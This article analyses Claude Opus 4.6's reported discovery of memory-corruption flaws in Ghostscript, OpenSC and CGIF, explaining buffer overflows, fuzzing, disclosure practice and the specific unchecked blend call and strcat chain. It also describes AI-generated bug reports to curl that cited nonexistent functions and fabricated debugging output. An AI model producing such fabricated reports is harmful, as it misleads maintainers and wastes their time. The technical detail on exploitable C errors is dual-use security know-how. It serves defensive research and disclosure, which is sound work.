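# Claude Opus 4.6 vulnerability findings in Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF

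## Background: memory errors and the report of February 2026

On 5 February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model. The same day, its Frontier Red Team, which probes the company's models for dangerous abilities, reported in a post that the model had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software and that the team had validated them (Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could use to do harm. Much of the coverage used the narrower word zero-day, which members of the same team later defined as a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, the people who manage a project and accept changes to it (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*).

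Carlini and colleagues described only three of the findings and wrote that maintainers had already patched all three. In Ghostscript, which processes PostScript and PDF files, a missing bounds check (a test that a read or write stays within the reserved memory) let a malformed file crash the program. In OpenSC, a set of smart-card tools, a series of string-joining operations could write past the end of the memory reserved for the result. In CGIF, a library that writes GIF images, the compressed image could be larger than the memory reserved for it.

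Before Anthropic's announcement, Google had introduced a bug-hunting AI agent, Big Sleep, in 2024, and Microsoft had announced in April 2025 that its Security Copilot helped find 20 flaws in open-source bootloaders, according to SC Media (2026), in *Anthropic*. Anthropic stressed that its model had needed little help, since the team gave it ordinary analysis tools and no special instructions. Logan Graham, who leads the Frontier Red Team, spoke of "a race between defenders and attackers" in Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*. The worry is that anyone who can find an unknown flaw can exploit it instead of reporting it. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same Thursday and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own rules, a first for its models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities*. Opus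 4.6 is now several generations old; Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* page lists successors up to Opus 5.5.

### The three projects and who depends on them

Carlini and colleagues began with open-source software because so much else runs on it. Underhill (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, credited Anthropic with the more specific statement that Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF are widely used. That statement is not in the post, but it is true, and better evidence for it comes from the people who distribute the three programs.

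Ghostscript dates from 1988. It converts PostScript and PDF, two formats for describing printed pages, into images, printer output or other document formats. PostScript is a full programming language, so opening a PostScript file means running a program that a stranger may have written. According to *What is Ghostscript?*, an introduction by Artifex, which owns the software, every major Linux distribution supplies Ghostscript, and developers build it into hardware, document management systems and PDF tools, so many people run it without knowing. In a 2024 alert, the UAE Cyber Security Council named ImageMagick, LibreOffice, GIMP, Inkscape, Scribus and the CUPS printing system among the software that uses it.

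An earlier flaw, which attackers were already exploiting, prompted that alert. Ghostscript's developers had added a sandbox, a restricted mode meant to stop a malicious document from reaching the rest of the machine, and had turned it on by default. The 2024 flaw bypassed this sandbox. According to SecurityWeek's *Attackers Exploiting Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Ghostscript*, Codean Labs, the security firm that found the flaw, warned that web services offering document conversion or previews often use Ghostscript "under the hood". Such services open files uploaded by anyone.

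OpenSC has a narrower group of users, but they use it for security-sensitive work. A smart card carries a chip that holds cryptographic keys, and OpenSC provides libraries and tools that let other software use those keys to log a person in, encrypt mail or sign a document. Red Hat Enterprise Linux, a commercial version of Linux common in large organisations, has used OpenSC to access smart cards since version 8. Red Hat's *Smart-card support in RHEL 8 and later* lists the US government's PIV and CAC cards among those that OpenSC handles; the CAC, or common access card, is the American military's identity card. The US Department of Defense requires administrators to install OpenSC on version 9 of that system, according to the 5 February 2026 edition of its security guide, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *RHEL 9 must have the opensc package installed* (2026). Most of the outside data that OpenSC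 handles is what a card sends back when the software queries it.

CGIF is by far the smallest of the three. Its developers describe it as "a GIF encoder written in C", meaning that it writes GIF files from pixels, whereas a decoder recovers pixels from GIF files. Short descriptions tend to omit this distinction. Carlini and colleagues called CGIF "a library for processing GIF files", and Axios called it "a tool that processes GIF files". Anthropic's later record of the finding, *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif* (2026), places the flaw in the encoder. Opening a hostile GIF does not by itself invoke CGIF, so an attacker has to get chosen pixels into a program that then uses CGIF to write a GIF from them.

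Such programs are common, mainly because libvips, an image-processing library, adopted CGIF as its GIF writer in 2021. In a test reported in libvips' *What's new in 8.12* (2021), making a small version of a 140-frame animation took 220 megabytes of memory and 5.6 seconds before the change, and 46 megabytes and 2.4 seconds after it. The users that libvips lists include Mastodon, MediaWiki, Ruby on Rails and sharp, an image library for JavaScript servers. Socket's *@img/sharp-libvips-linux-x64* listing shows about 30 million downloads a week for one prebuilt package that bundles CGIF for sharp on Linux. That figure overstates how many programs use CGIF, because automated builds download the same package repeatedly and many programs that include it never write a GIF.

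### How a C program damages its own memory

The three projects are written in C, and most of what went wrong in them follows from how C handles memory. A C program stores data in buffers, which are blocks of memory of a set size. C doesn't stop the program from writing past the end of a buffer. Languages such as Python, Java and Rust check that each position is inside the buffer before they read or write there. In C, programmers have to write each of these checks themselves, and eventually someone leaves one out.

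Suppose a shop's program reserves a 16-byte buffer for a customer's name, and the next 4 bytes in memory hold that customer's discount, which is 0 percent. The program reads names from a file and copies them into the buffer without checking their length. A 20-byte name fills the buffer, and its last 4 bytes overwrite the discount. This is a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a reserved block of memory than the block can hold. The program lacks a bounds check, a single comparison that would let it reject any name longer than 16 bytes.

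The customer's discount depends on those last 4 bytes. If the name is the letter A repeated twenty times, each A is stored as the number 65, and the four that spill over are read together as a discount of 1,094,795,585 percent. The program will probably print nonsense or stop. But if the person who prepared the file chose the four bytes 100, 0, 0 and 0, then on an ordinary computer the discount becomes 100 percent and the program continues normally. Both cases are memory corruption, which means a program writes to memory it should not touch. Both result from the same mistake in the code, but only in the second has someone deliberately exploited it.

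A program can also access memory before the start of a buffer. If it calculates the position of its next write by subtraction and gets minus 3, it writes the byte 3 places before the start. Programmers call this an underflow, and a check of only the upper limit will miss it.

What an overflow overwrites depends on where the buffer is. C programs keep most of their data in two regions, the stack and the heap. The stack holds the working variables of the functions that are currently running, along with the return address, the place in the code where the processor should continue when the current function ends. Stack buffers usually have a fixed size that the programmer chose based on an assumption about how long the data could get. An overflow there can replace the return address and so change which code runs next. The heap holds blocks of memory that the program requests while it runs, often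 after calculating how much room it will need. Heap overflows therefore typically come from a wrong calculation, and they overwrite neighbouring blocks or the records of which memory is free.

A crash is the milder result. It usually happens when the stray write, or a later step that relies on the damaged data, touches memory that the operating system never allocated to the program, and the system shuts the program down. The user loses some work, or a website's converter stops until somebody restarts it, which security people call denial of service. Controlled corruption is worse because the attacker picks the values, and the right ones can make the program run the attacker's own instructions with all of the program's access. Getting from a crash to controlled corruption can be hard. Operating systems shuffle the layout of memory at each start, and compilers place guard values on the stack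 so that the program halts if an overflow has altered them. These defenses turn some attempted takeovers into crashes.

A file that makes a program crash is a proof of concept, which shows that the flaw is real but not how much further an attacker could go. Catalogue entries often leave this open too. Securitricks' *CVE-2026-30141* (2026) describes a buffer overflow in an unrelated GIF library that allows an attacker to cause a crash "or potentially execute arbitrary code". The flaw has a score of 9.8 out of 10, even though the entry lists code execution only as a possibility.

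### How people find, catalogue and report such flaws

The standard tool for finding memory errors is the fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones break it. Better fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning they record which parts of the code each input reached, keep the inputs that reached something new, and vary those. This works very well, but a fuzzer can run faulty code many times without triggering the fault. It could run the shop program's copying step a million times with names of 16 bytes or fewer, for example, and the error would never occur. OpenSC and CGIF both display a fuzzing-status badge on their project pages, so both had already been tested before Anthropic's team examined them.

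An address sanitizer can detect memory errors even when they don't cause a crash. The developer builds a special version of the program in which the compiler surrounds each buffer with forbidden zones and adds a check to every read and write. In the shop example, the 20-byte name with the well-chosen ending causes no crash, but the sanitizer would halt the program at the seventeenth byte and report the line responsible. The checks slow a program down considerably, so developers use them in testing and leave them out of the version they ship. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory corruption because a crash or a sanitizer report confirms a suspected error, whereas a program with faulty logic may go on running normally.

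A confirmed flaw may receive a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The Ghostscript flaw of 2024 is CVE-2024-29510. Maintainers, Linux distributors and companies' security scanners can all use this number to identify the same bug. If maintainers fix a flaw and nobody requests a number, tools that search by CVE will not find it.

CVSS is a standard scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of a vulnerability. An assessor answers fixed questions about whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs an account or some action by the victim, and how badly secrecy, integrity and availability suffer. A formula turns the answers into a score, with "high" starting at 7.0 and "critical" at 9.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-4985* (2026) gives 5.3, or "medium", to a different CGIF flaw from the one Claude found. An attacker could reach that flaw over a network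 without an account, but the only harm the assessor recorded was a limited loss of availability. The scores are a rough guide to danger, since the UAE council listed the 2024 Ghostscript flaw at 6.3, also "medium", in the same alert that warned of attackers using it to run their own code. Carlini and colleagues attached no CVSS scores to their findings, so "high-severity" in their post is the team's own judgement.

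Coordinated disclosure is the custom of telling the maintainer about a flaw first and publishing the details only after a fix or a deadline, commonly 90 days. The delay gives users time to update before attackers learn where to look, but not always enough. Artifex fixed CVE-2024-29510 in early May 2024 and Codean Labs held its write-up back until July, but reports of attacks followed shortly after publication, and anyone who had not installed the May version was exposed. A language model can also find flaws faster than a small group of volunteers can fix them, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that a 90-day window will remain workable at that volume.

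## How the findings were produced and checked

Carlini and colleagues ran Claude in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. It contained the latest versions of open-source projects, standard utilities such as Python, and the fuzzers and debuggers that a human analyst would use (a debugger lets someone pause a program and inspect its memory). The team gave Claude no special instructions and built no custom harness, which is extra software that gives a model specialist knowledge and steers it through a task. They wanted to test what the model could do "out of the box".

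Graham told Nolan that researchers set the goal of finding security flaws in selected software, and that the model chose its own methods. So the team picked the targets, but it has not explained how it chose them.

Searching only the latest versions rules out flaws that have already been fixed, but not those that have been reported and remain unfixed. It is not quite clear whether Claude could have looked up such reports. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described testing a later model in a container with no internet access, and wrote that the setup was the same simple one as in their earlier exercises. If those exercises include the February work, Claude could not have searched a project's bug tracker, though it may have seen some old reports in training. The February post mentions no check of the findings against existing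 reports.

### From a crash to a validated finding

Language models sometimes report bugs that don't exist, such as an overflow in a function that checks its lengths correctly, and a reader may need hours to rule one out. The team guarded against this by focusing on memory corruption, where a crash or a sanitizer report confirms the error. As a result, they largely passed over logic errors, such as a login page that accepts any password. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that tools like address sanitizers "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". Their evidence was 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, all of which proved to be true positives.

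A "true positive" is not necessarily a vulnerability. In its March account of the Firefox work, Anthropic counted 22 vulnerabilities from those 112 reports. Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic acknowledged that some of the other test cases were unrelated to security.

The shop program from the background section shows how that can happen. Its overflow is real, but a colleague may have reported it last year. If only the shop's owner can edit the file of names, no attacker can reach it. And if the next 4 bytes in memory hold nothing that matters, the overflow does little harm. A crash alone doesn't show whether the flaw is new, whether an attacker can reach it, or how severe it is.

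Carlini and colleagues knew that many crashes are minor, so they next had Claude critique the crashes, remove duplicates and rank what remained. Without removing duplicates, a headline number could be much too high, because a single missing bounds check can produce hundreds of different crashing files. However, Claude was reviewing its own work and could repeat its original misunderstanding, and duplicates can remain after this step. Duplicates were also a problem in a far larger Anthropic programme with newer models. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that three of the company's published totals fell in November 2026, partly because many findings it had reported were duplicates of its other findings.

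There is some evidence on how well Claude ranks severity, but it also comes from the later model. Carlini and colleagues report that contractors paid by Anthropic reviewed 198 of that model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, and were within one level in 98%. Maintainers, who know how people use their software, may judge severity differently.

After the automated steps in the first round, Anthropic's security researchers validated each vulnerability and wrote the patches by hand. As the number of findings grew, the company brought in outside researchers to help with both. Axios reported that a member of Anthropic's team or an outside researcher had validated each of the more than 500 vulnerabilities. A human reviewer can notice that a crash needs settings nobody uses, or that the documentation already warns about the behaviour. Writing the patch is a further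 check, because the researcher has to work out what causes the fault, and a patch based on a wrong diagnosis tends not to stop the crash.

The review is the most reassuring part of the process, but it is also the least described. Carlini and colleagues do not explain what a reviewer had to establish before calling a finding valid, how often reviewers disagreed with Claude, or who the outside researchers were. They had only begun reporting the flaws when they published, so maintainers had not yet judged most of the 500. They wrote that the process "optimized for reducing false positives", which probably means it also discarded some real flaws. If so, the model found more than the team counted.

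Checking everything by hand soon became difficult. In the Firefox work, three Anthropic researchers examined the first bug before the team filed it, and by the time they finished, Claude had produced fifty more crashing inputs. Mozilla then encouraged the team to send everything in bulk without validating each case. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* still states that a human researcher has "generally" reviewed each report. Yet Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) lists 5,087 findings reported to maintainers by 2 November, and the company sent 3,225 of them directly, without the independent check by an outside firm that the rest received. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic warns on the dashboard that the findings it sent directly may include false positives.

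### What Anthropic did not report

Carlini and colleagues report a figure of 500 vulnerabilities but do not give the number of projects they searched, the number of candidates they rejected, the false-positive rate or the cost. They also do not compare the results with those of other models or tools on the same code. A reader in the forum thread *Opus 4.6 uncovers 500 zero-day flaws in open-source code* (2026) looked for more in the system card, the technical document Anthropic publishes with each model, and found only a reference back to the post. The same reader asked for a full list of CVEs and CVSS ratings.

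What the result means depends on how many projects the model searched. Finding 500 flaws in 50 projects, an average of ten each, would suggest that the model can find serious flaws in almost any project, whereas finding 500 in 5,000 would mean that it found none in at least 90% of them.

Rejected candidates matter because people have to spend time rejecting them. The security writer Bruce Schneier raised this issue about Anthropic's later Mythos model in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*: "We have been shown a highlight reel of spectacular successes." He added that researchers studying similar models had found that those that detect nearly every real bug also report plausible flaws in correct code. Skilled people still need to sort the output of such a model, and any estimate of what the method can do should include their time.

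Later figures only partly fill this gap. According to Anthropic, outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by November. That rate covers several Claude models, and the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates, prioritizing those that looked most serious. A finding also counted as confirmed if somebody had already reported it or if the maintainer was unlikely to fix it, for instance because the faulty code is not normally reachable.

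In a less flattering outside test of the model itself, *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, Walker (2026) found that with good prompting and tools, Opus 4.6 could spot up to a quarter of the vulnerabilities in single C functions, but it raised many false alarms and its results varied between runs. Walker's company, ZeroPath, sells a competing product and would benefit from the conclusion that the model needs a larger system around it. Still, the result is consistent with Anthropic's process, which would not need so many filters if the model's raw output had few errors.

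One cost figure Anthropic has published for Opus 4.6, about $4,000, covers several hundred attempts in the Firefox project to turn known bugs into working attacks, not to find them. The nearest figure for discovery is for Mythos, where a thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw there cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues cautioned that this number makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed. The same caution applies to any price per bug that leaves out failed runs.

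In February the team called Opus 4.6 "notably better" than earlier models at finding serious flaws, but gave no figures. It pointed out that fuzzers had run for millions of hours of processor time on some of the projects and missed what Claude found. This is decent evidence that the model adds something to fuzzing, but the two weren't compared on equal terms, and the post doesn't count the flaws that fuzzers catch and Claude misses.

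The April post includes a benchmark with a known number of attempts. Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source repositories, and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control over which code the program runs next. Opus 4.6 reached the first level in 150 to 175 cases, the second in about 100 and the third in one. Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic's cheaper line of models, did about equally well. A single third-level crash is hard to reconcile with 500 high-severity vulnerabilities. The February search may have involved many more attempts per project, and the team may have used a looser standard of severity than the benchmark's upper levels. Outsiders can't tell which without the missing numbers.

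### What false reports cost maintainers

A false report that takes a few minutes to send with a chatbot can take a volunteer a whole evening to deal with. The best-documented case is curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, which its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates has some 30 billion installations. Since 2019 the project had offered a bug bounty, a cash reward for reporting a genuine vulnerability, and by July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 of them.

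By then the scheme was in trouble. Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop" and that only about 5% of all submissions were genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four members of the seven-person security team spent half an hour to three hours each on every report. On those figures, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every genuine vulnerability. Some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

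A report from May 2025 shows why false reports can take maintainers hours to check. It described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol, and included a proof of concept and the output of a debugging session. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts from a talk by Stenberg that the function named in the report did not exist in curl and the debugging session was fabricated. A maintainer can't dismiss such a report at a glance because it looks like a report of a real bug. Anthropic's validation helps because, if someone has already reproduced the crash on the real program, the maintainer doesn't have to start by checking whether the function exists.

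In the same talk, Stenberg estimated that one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, and that the rate had dropped to one in 20 or 30. The rewards ran from $500 to $10,000, and Stenberg suspected that the money was attracting people who pasted in chatbot output. The project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026, four days before Anthropic announced its 500 findings. Reports fell, although Stenberg noted in his weekly message of 12 February 2026 that slop was already reaching the new inbox. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) later wrote that the inflow had "dried out substantially", but he could not separate the effect of ending the rewards from that of changing reporting sites at the same time. The project went back to the old site in March, still without paying for reports.

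Stenberg did not object to careful use of AI tools, and in a weekly message of 17 October 2025 described working through 809 potential issues that two such tools had generated. About 15% of these, roughly 120, were problems that the project then fixed. This still took a lot of sorting, but the people running the tools were working with the project, and the fixes were worthwhile.

By autumn 2026, Stenberg was writing in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and neighbouring posts that the invented reports had practically vanished since the spring, but accurate ones were arriving faster than the team could handle. *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my*, a blog response to Anthropic's February post, had predicted that a sudden influx of reports would mean a lot of work for tired maintainers even if every report were correct.

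Anthropic's own reports have both helped maintainers and added to their work. In September 2026 one of its researchers used the company's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects for flaws, to find one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl for years. The report included a complete way to reproduce the fault, and the curl team confirmed it within hours, as Stenberg recounts in *A UAF turned RCE*. In November, after curl had enrolled in the service, the scanner sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers judged 41 of them to be real flaws, of which five were low-severity vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and the change proposed in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it warned about. When Stenberg wrote, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed and he was wondering whether curl should stay in the programme.

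## Ghostscript: a missing bounds check in font handling

A PostScript or PDF document can include its own fonts, so whoever makes the document controls their contents. The Ghostscript flaw is in code that processes such fonts.

### Fonts as small programs

A Type 1 font, a format that Adobe designed for PostScript, stores the shape of each character as a small program of numbers and instructions, called a charstring. Ghostscript puts each number it reads on top of a pile, the operand stack, and uses the numbers on the stack when it reads an instruction. To draw a straight line, for example, a charstring can contain 50 and 200 followed by the line instruction, which uses them as distances across and up.

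The stack has a fixed size. Adobe's limit for Type 1 fonts is 24 numbers, according to the source code of a font tool on CTAN, an archive of typesetting software. Any program that runs charstrings must check that the stack has room before adding a number, and that it holds enough numbers before removing any. Suppose a charstring contains a division instruction, which needs two numbers, but the stack is empty. Without the second check, the program reads whatever is in memory just before the stack and divides that. Properly made fonts never cause this, so a missing check causes no trouble in ordinary use and can go unnoticed for years.

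Ghostscript runs charstrings in several places. Debian's copy of `gstype1.c` contains the main interpreter for Type 1 charstrings. A second interpreter handles Type 2, a later and more compact format. The file `gdevpsfx.c` converts Type 1 charstrings to Type 2, which Ghostscript may need to do when it writes a document's fonts into a new PDF. The converter goes through each charstring twice, first to collect the hints (instructions that help align strokes to the pixels of a screen or printer) and then to write the result. It keeps track of the charstring's numbers on its own operand stack.

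In a source code comment beside another routine that reads charstrings, Artifex's developers wrote, "It's really unfortunate that we have to duplicate so much parsing code", and explained that separating the shared part would take more restructuring than they were prepared to do. Duplicated code is a security problem because a developer who adds a missing check in one place has to remember to add it everywhere else.

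Some of the code is shared, including the function gs_type1_blend, which handles Multiple Master fonts. These contain several versions of each character, such as a light one and a bold one, and a program can mix them to get the weights in between. The charstring puts the values to be mixed on the stack, followed by a count of them. The function reads the count, moves down the stack by that many places, and adjusts the numbers there. In the 2022 version, it tests whether the count makes sense for the kind of mix but not whether the stack holds that many numbers, so the code that calls the function has to test that first.

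If the caller does not check the count, and it is larger than the number of values on the operand stack, the function goes past the bottom of the stack and changes other data. This is an underflow. SC Media called the flaw a "stack buffer underflow", and The Hacker News (2026) described a missing bounds check. Both are correct, because the missing check causes the underflow. In SC Media's phrase, "stack" means the memory region of that name, which contains the converter's operand stack.

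### How Claude found the unchecked call

Carlini and colleagues report that Claude first tried fuzzing Ghostscript and then reading its code, but neither produced significant findings. Claude then turned to the project's commit history, the record of changes to its source code, and quickly found a commit that looked relevant to security.

According to Cyber Security News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Released with Improved Cybersecurity* (2026), the commit concerned stack bounds checking in font handling. Claude reasoned that if the developers had added a check, the code must have been vulnerable before. The latest version no longer had that flaw, but the same mistake could still exist elsewhere. Claude looked for other calls to the same function and found one in gdevpsfx.c that lacked the check.

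Claude then made a file that crashed Ghostscript. Reading the code alone could not establish that the missing check was harmful, because an earlier step might have rejected any font with a false count. The crash showed that a document could reach the faulty call. Carlini and colleagues reported nothing beyond the crash.

They do not explain why fuzzing failed here, but there are two likely reasons, neither of which affects someone reading the source code. First, a fuzzer reaches this call only if it produces a document with the right kind of font and Ghostscript converts that font. Second, Type 1 charstrings are usually encrypted with a simple cipher in which each byte affects how the next ones decode, so a fuzzer that changes one byte at random tends to turn the rest of the charstring into nonsense.

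### What the fix changed

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Ghostscript's maintainers had patched the flaw, but they did not link to the patch. Two weeks later, an outside reader tried to identify it in a message to a public mailing list on open-source security, *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* (Malcolm, 2026). Malcolm wrote that the patch "appears to be" a commit whose identifier begins 4e392a82, which no Ghostscript release yet included. The commit refers to bug 709080 in the project's tracker, but that bug report was not public, so readers could not use it to confirm that the commit fixed the flaw Anthropic had found.

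The source code supports the match, at least in outline. In Debian's 2012 copy of *gdevpsfx.c*, the converter calls gs_type1_blend without any test. Artifex's 2026 version runs two tests before the call. The first checks that the stack is not empty. The second checks whether moving down the stack by the count the font supplied would go outside it. If so, Ghostscript rejects the font as invalid.

The developers added many other checks to the file between 2012 and 2026, so comparing the two versions cannot prove which lines came from 4e392a82. For instance, the line instruction now requires two numbers on the stack and the curve instruction requires six, but the 2012 code did not check for them. Still, the two tests before the blend call fit the reported flaw closely and are probably the main part of the fix.

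The fix is very small for a vulnerability listed as high-severity. This is normal for memory errors in C, where the damage depends on what the program overwrites and has little to do with the length of the fix.

### Earlier errors of the same kind

Ghostscript's developers had long known that their font code needed more checks. In January 2010 a user found a crash in the Type 2 interpreter that an attacker could use for denial of service, and Woehrmann (2010) reported it to the project in *Bug 691043*. Ken Sharp, a developer, fixed it within two days but noted that this was "not a totally comprehensive fix". A comprehensive one would need "a fairly major inspection and overhaul" of both interpreters and of similar code in pdfwrite, the part of Ghostscript that produces PDF files. Vumetric's *Vulnerabilities > Artifex > Ghostscript Fonts* lists the bug as CVE-2010-4054, with a score of 4.3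 out of 10.

The converter in gdevpsfx.c is part of the code that pdfwrite uses, so Sharp's warning covered it about sixteen years before Anthropic announced Claude's finding.

In June 2013 another developer, Chris Liddell, added "some lower bounds checking for the operand stack", according to the commit message, to one of the Type 1 interpreters that pdfwrite uses. The message doesn't include a file name, but the description fits gdevpsfx.c. The 2012 version of that file checks that the stack has room before adding a number, but generally doesn't check that the stack holds enough numbers before using them. If Liddell was working on this file, he missed the blend call or left it for later.

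The 2013 commit also made Ghostscript crash on a Japanese font supplied with Apple's computers. Preining, a member of the TeX Live typesetting project, found the crash in newer versions of Ghostscript and tested successive versions of the code until he traced it to Liddell's commit. Removing the commit stopped the crash. Liddell was puzzled because the font was not a Type 1 font, but he fixed the problem once he had a copy of the font.

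Real documents contain many slightly broken fonts, and users expect them to print, which helps explain why the developers did not add checks everywhere. According to a comment in gdevpsfx.c, Ghostscript used to reject a charstring that stopped without an end instruction. It now assumes that the instruction is there, because some fonts leave it out. Stricter code is safer against hostile documents, but it can also reject documents that have printed correctly for years.

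In January 2018, *Bug 698903* (hanno, 2018) reported another underflow, in the Type 2 interpreter, with address sanitizer output attached. The operand stack occupied 192 bytes, enough for 48 four-byte numbers, and the program had tried to read a number starting 8 bytes before it. Liddell fixed the bug the next day.

Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, found more errors of this kind. *OSV-2022-724*, *OSV-2022-866* (2022) and *OSV-2022-1021* describe three underflows in the same Type 2 interpreter, and each needed a separate fix. *OSV-2025-63* (2025) describes another in the main Type 1 interpreter. So fuzzers could find such errors in Ghostscript's font code, though they had not found the one in the converter. All four of the OSS-Fuzz findings were 4-byte reads, whereas gs_type1_blend changes the numbers it reaches, so the flaw Claude found could corrupt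 memory.

Carlini and colleagues also did not link the commit that gave Claude the idea. Its description as a stack check for font handling could fit several of these fixes, or a different change.

### Searching from an old fix

Security researchers have long used old fixes to find new flaws. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that a patch "provides a roadmap to the bug", referring to attackers who study a patch to attack people who have not installed it. A patch also shows what kind of mistake the developers made, and they may have made it more than once.

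In January 2025, about a year before Anthropic's announcement, a human researcher reported a buffer overflow in how Ghostscript handled a font's "$Blend" data (zhutyra, 2025, *Bug 708241*). This error is different from the one Claude found and is in different code, but both involve Multiple Master fonts.

Carlini and colleagues say that Claude works as a human researcher would, for example by looking for similar bugs that past fixes missed. Anyone who suspected this function could have found its other callers with a simple text search. Yet the unchecked call was in the code by 2012 and stayed there for about thirteen years, through Liddell's round of checks and years of fuzzing. Most likely, nobody had time to follow up every old fix, which is dull work and usually finds nothing.

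A model that does this work without being told to is useful, even if a competent person could take each step. In Ghostscript, Claude also gave up on two failing approaches and tried a third. Carlini and colleagues do not report how many old commits Claude followed up without success.

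## OpenSC: unchecked string joining and a dispute over the finding

OpenSC often builds text from parts, such as a label followed by a value read from a card. Claude reported a flaw in code that does this with strcat, a standard C function that appends one string to another without checking whether there is room.

### Joining strings in C

C marks the end of a string with a zero byte, so a string of 8 characters takes up 9 bytes. The function strcat joins two strings by finding the zero byte that ends the first, copying the second string in from that point, and adding a new zero byte at the end. It has no parameter for the size of the buffer that holds the first string, so the programmer cannot supply that information.

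Suppose a program has a 16-byte buffer for a line of text about a card reader. The program first writes "Reader: ", which is 8 characters counting the space. Appending "Office" brings the total to 14 characters, or 15 bytes with the zero byte that ends the string, which fits. Appending "Reception" instead makes 17 characters, or 18 bytes, so the last two bytes are written past the end of the buffer.

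Several calls are riskier than one, because each uses up room that the next one needs. If the program appends "Office" and then " 12", the string again reaches 17 characters and overflows the buffer, although no single piece is longer than 8. The programmer has to check the total length, and anyone who later adds another piece has to check it again.

But many strcat calls are harmless. If the only possible reader names are "Office" and "Home", and the program appends nothing else, the buffer is always big enough.

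The function strlcat, from the OpenBSD operating system, also takes the full size of the buffer and never writes past it. In the example, the programmer passes 16, and strlcat adds the first seven letters of "Reception" and a zero byte, leaving "Reader: Recepti". It returns 17, the length the whole string would have had, so the program can detect that text is missing. The usual C library on Linux lacked strlcat for many years, and projects that wanted it shipped their own copies. Debian's *strlcat.c* is a version from 2001, and Debian's *CVS libmusclecard/src* shows a smart-card library adding a later version.

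Cutting a string short can cause errors too. In an older commit, *fixed potential string overflow*, OpenSC's developers replaced strcat with strlcat in a tool for Cryptoflex smart cards. The tool joins "3F00", the identifier of a card's top-level directory, to a location that the user can give as an option. The new code ignores strlcat's return value, so if the location is too long, the tool uses a shortened one. That is still much better than an overflow, though the overflow was probably never much of a security risk because only the person running the tool could cause it.

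### How Claude chose the code

According to Carlini and colleagues, Claude tried fuzzing and reading the code, but both failed, as they had with Ghostscript. Claude then searched OpenSC for calls to functions that programmers often misuse, such as strcat and strrchr, the examples given by The Hacker News. It found a place where several strcat calls follow one another. According to Cyber Security News, the buffer there holds 4,096 bytes, and Claude concluded that it could overflow under specific conditions.

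Outside readers soon pointed out that searching for strcat takes no skill. In a Mastodon thread by dangoodin, *I'm curious to know what people think about Anthropic's claim*, one user thought existing scanners should have caught these bugs, "especially strcat use". Another was stunned that anyone who had fixed one strcat bug would not search the code for other strcat calls.

A text search finds every call, but most of them may be harmless, so someone still has to work out how long the strings in each call can get. If the OpenSC finding is right, Claude's contribution was to recognise that this group of calls could overflow.

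The team also found that existing fuzzers had rarely run the line in question, and attributed this to the number of preconditions. For example, a line might run only if the card is of a certain type, holds a certain file, and has a certain entry in that file. A fuzzer has to meet all three conditions at once, while someone reading the source can see what the line requires.

An attacker, like a fuzzer, has to meet every precondition, and if any two conflict, nobody can trigger the overflow. A demonstration would therefore be useful, even though the preconditions explain why fuzzers missed the flaw.

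Carlini and colleagues describe a proof of concept for Ghostscript and one for CGIF, but none for OpenSC. Since they validated every finding, they may have had a crashing input or a sanitizer report for OpenSC and left it out.

### The change OpenSC made

Malcolm wrote that the OpenSC fix "appears to be" commit 9ab1daf2. A user in dangoodin's thread linked to the same commit and said it contained the code highlighted in Anthropic's post, so this match is more certain than the one for Ghostscript. The user also noted that the commit gave no details about the fix.

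The explanation is in pull request 3554, the proposal that brought the change into the project. Schwartz (2026) quoted it in *Re*, a reply to Malcolm on the same mailing list: "The strcat is a magnet to any static analysis tools and CVEs." Static analysis tools look for errors in source code without running it. The pull request's author proposed replacing strcat with strlcat, which they called "safe", with the quotation marks in the original.

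Schwartz, who wrote from an address at the Linux distribution Gentoo, took this to mean that the developers were fed up with "security report harassment". In this interpretation, which Schwartz introduced with "I think", the developers thought the change was pointless and made it only so that AI tools would stop reporting the call.

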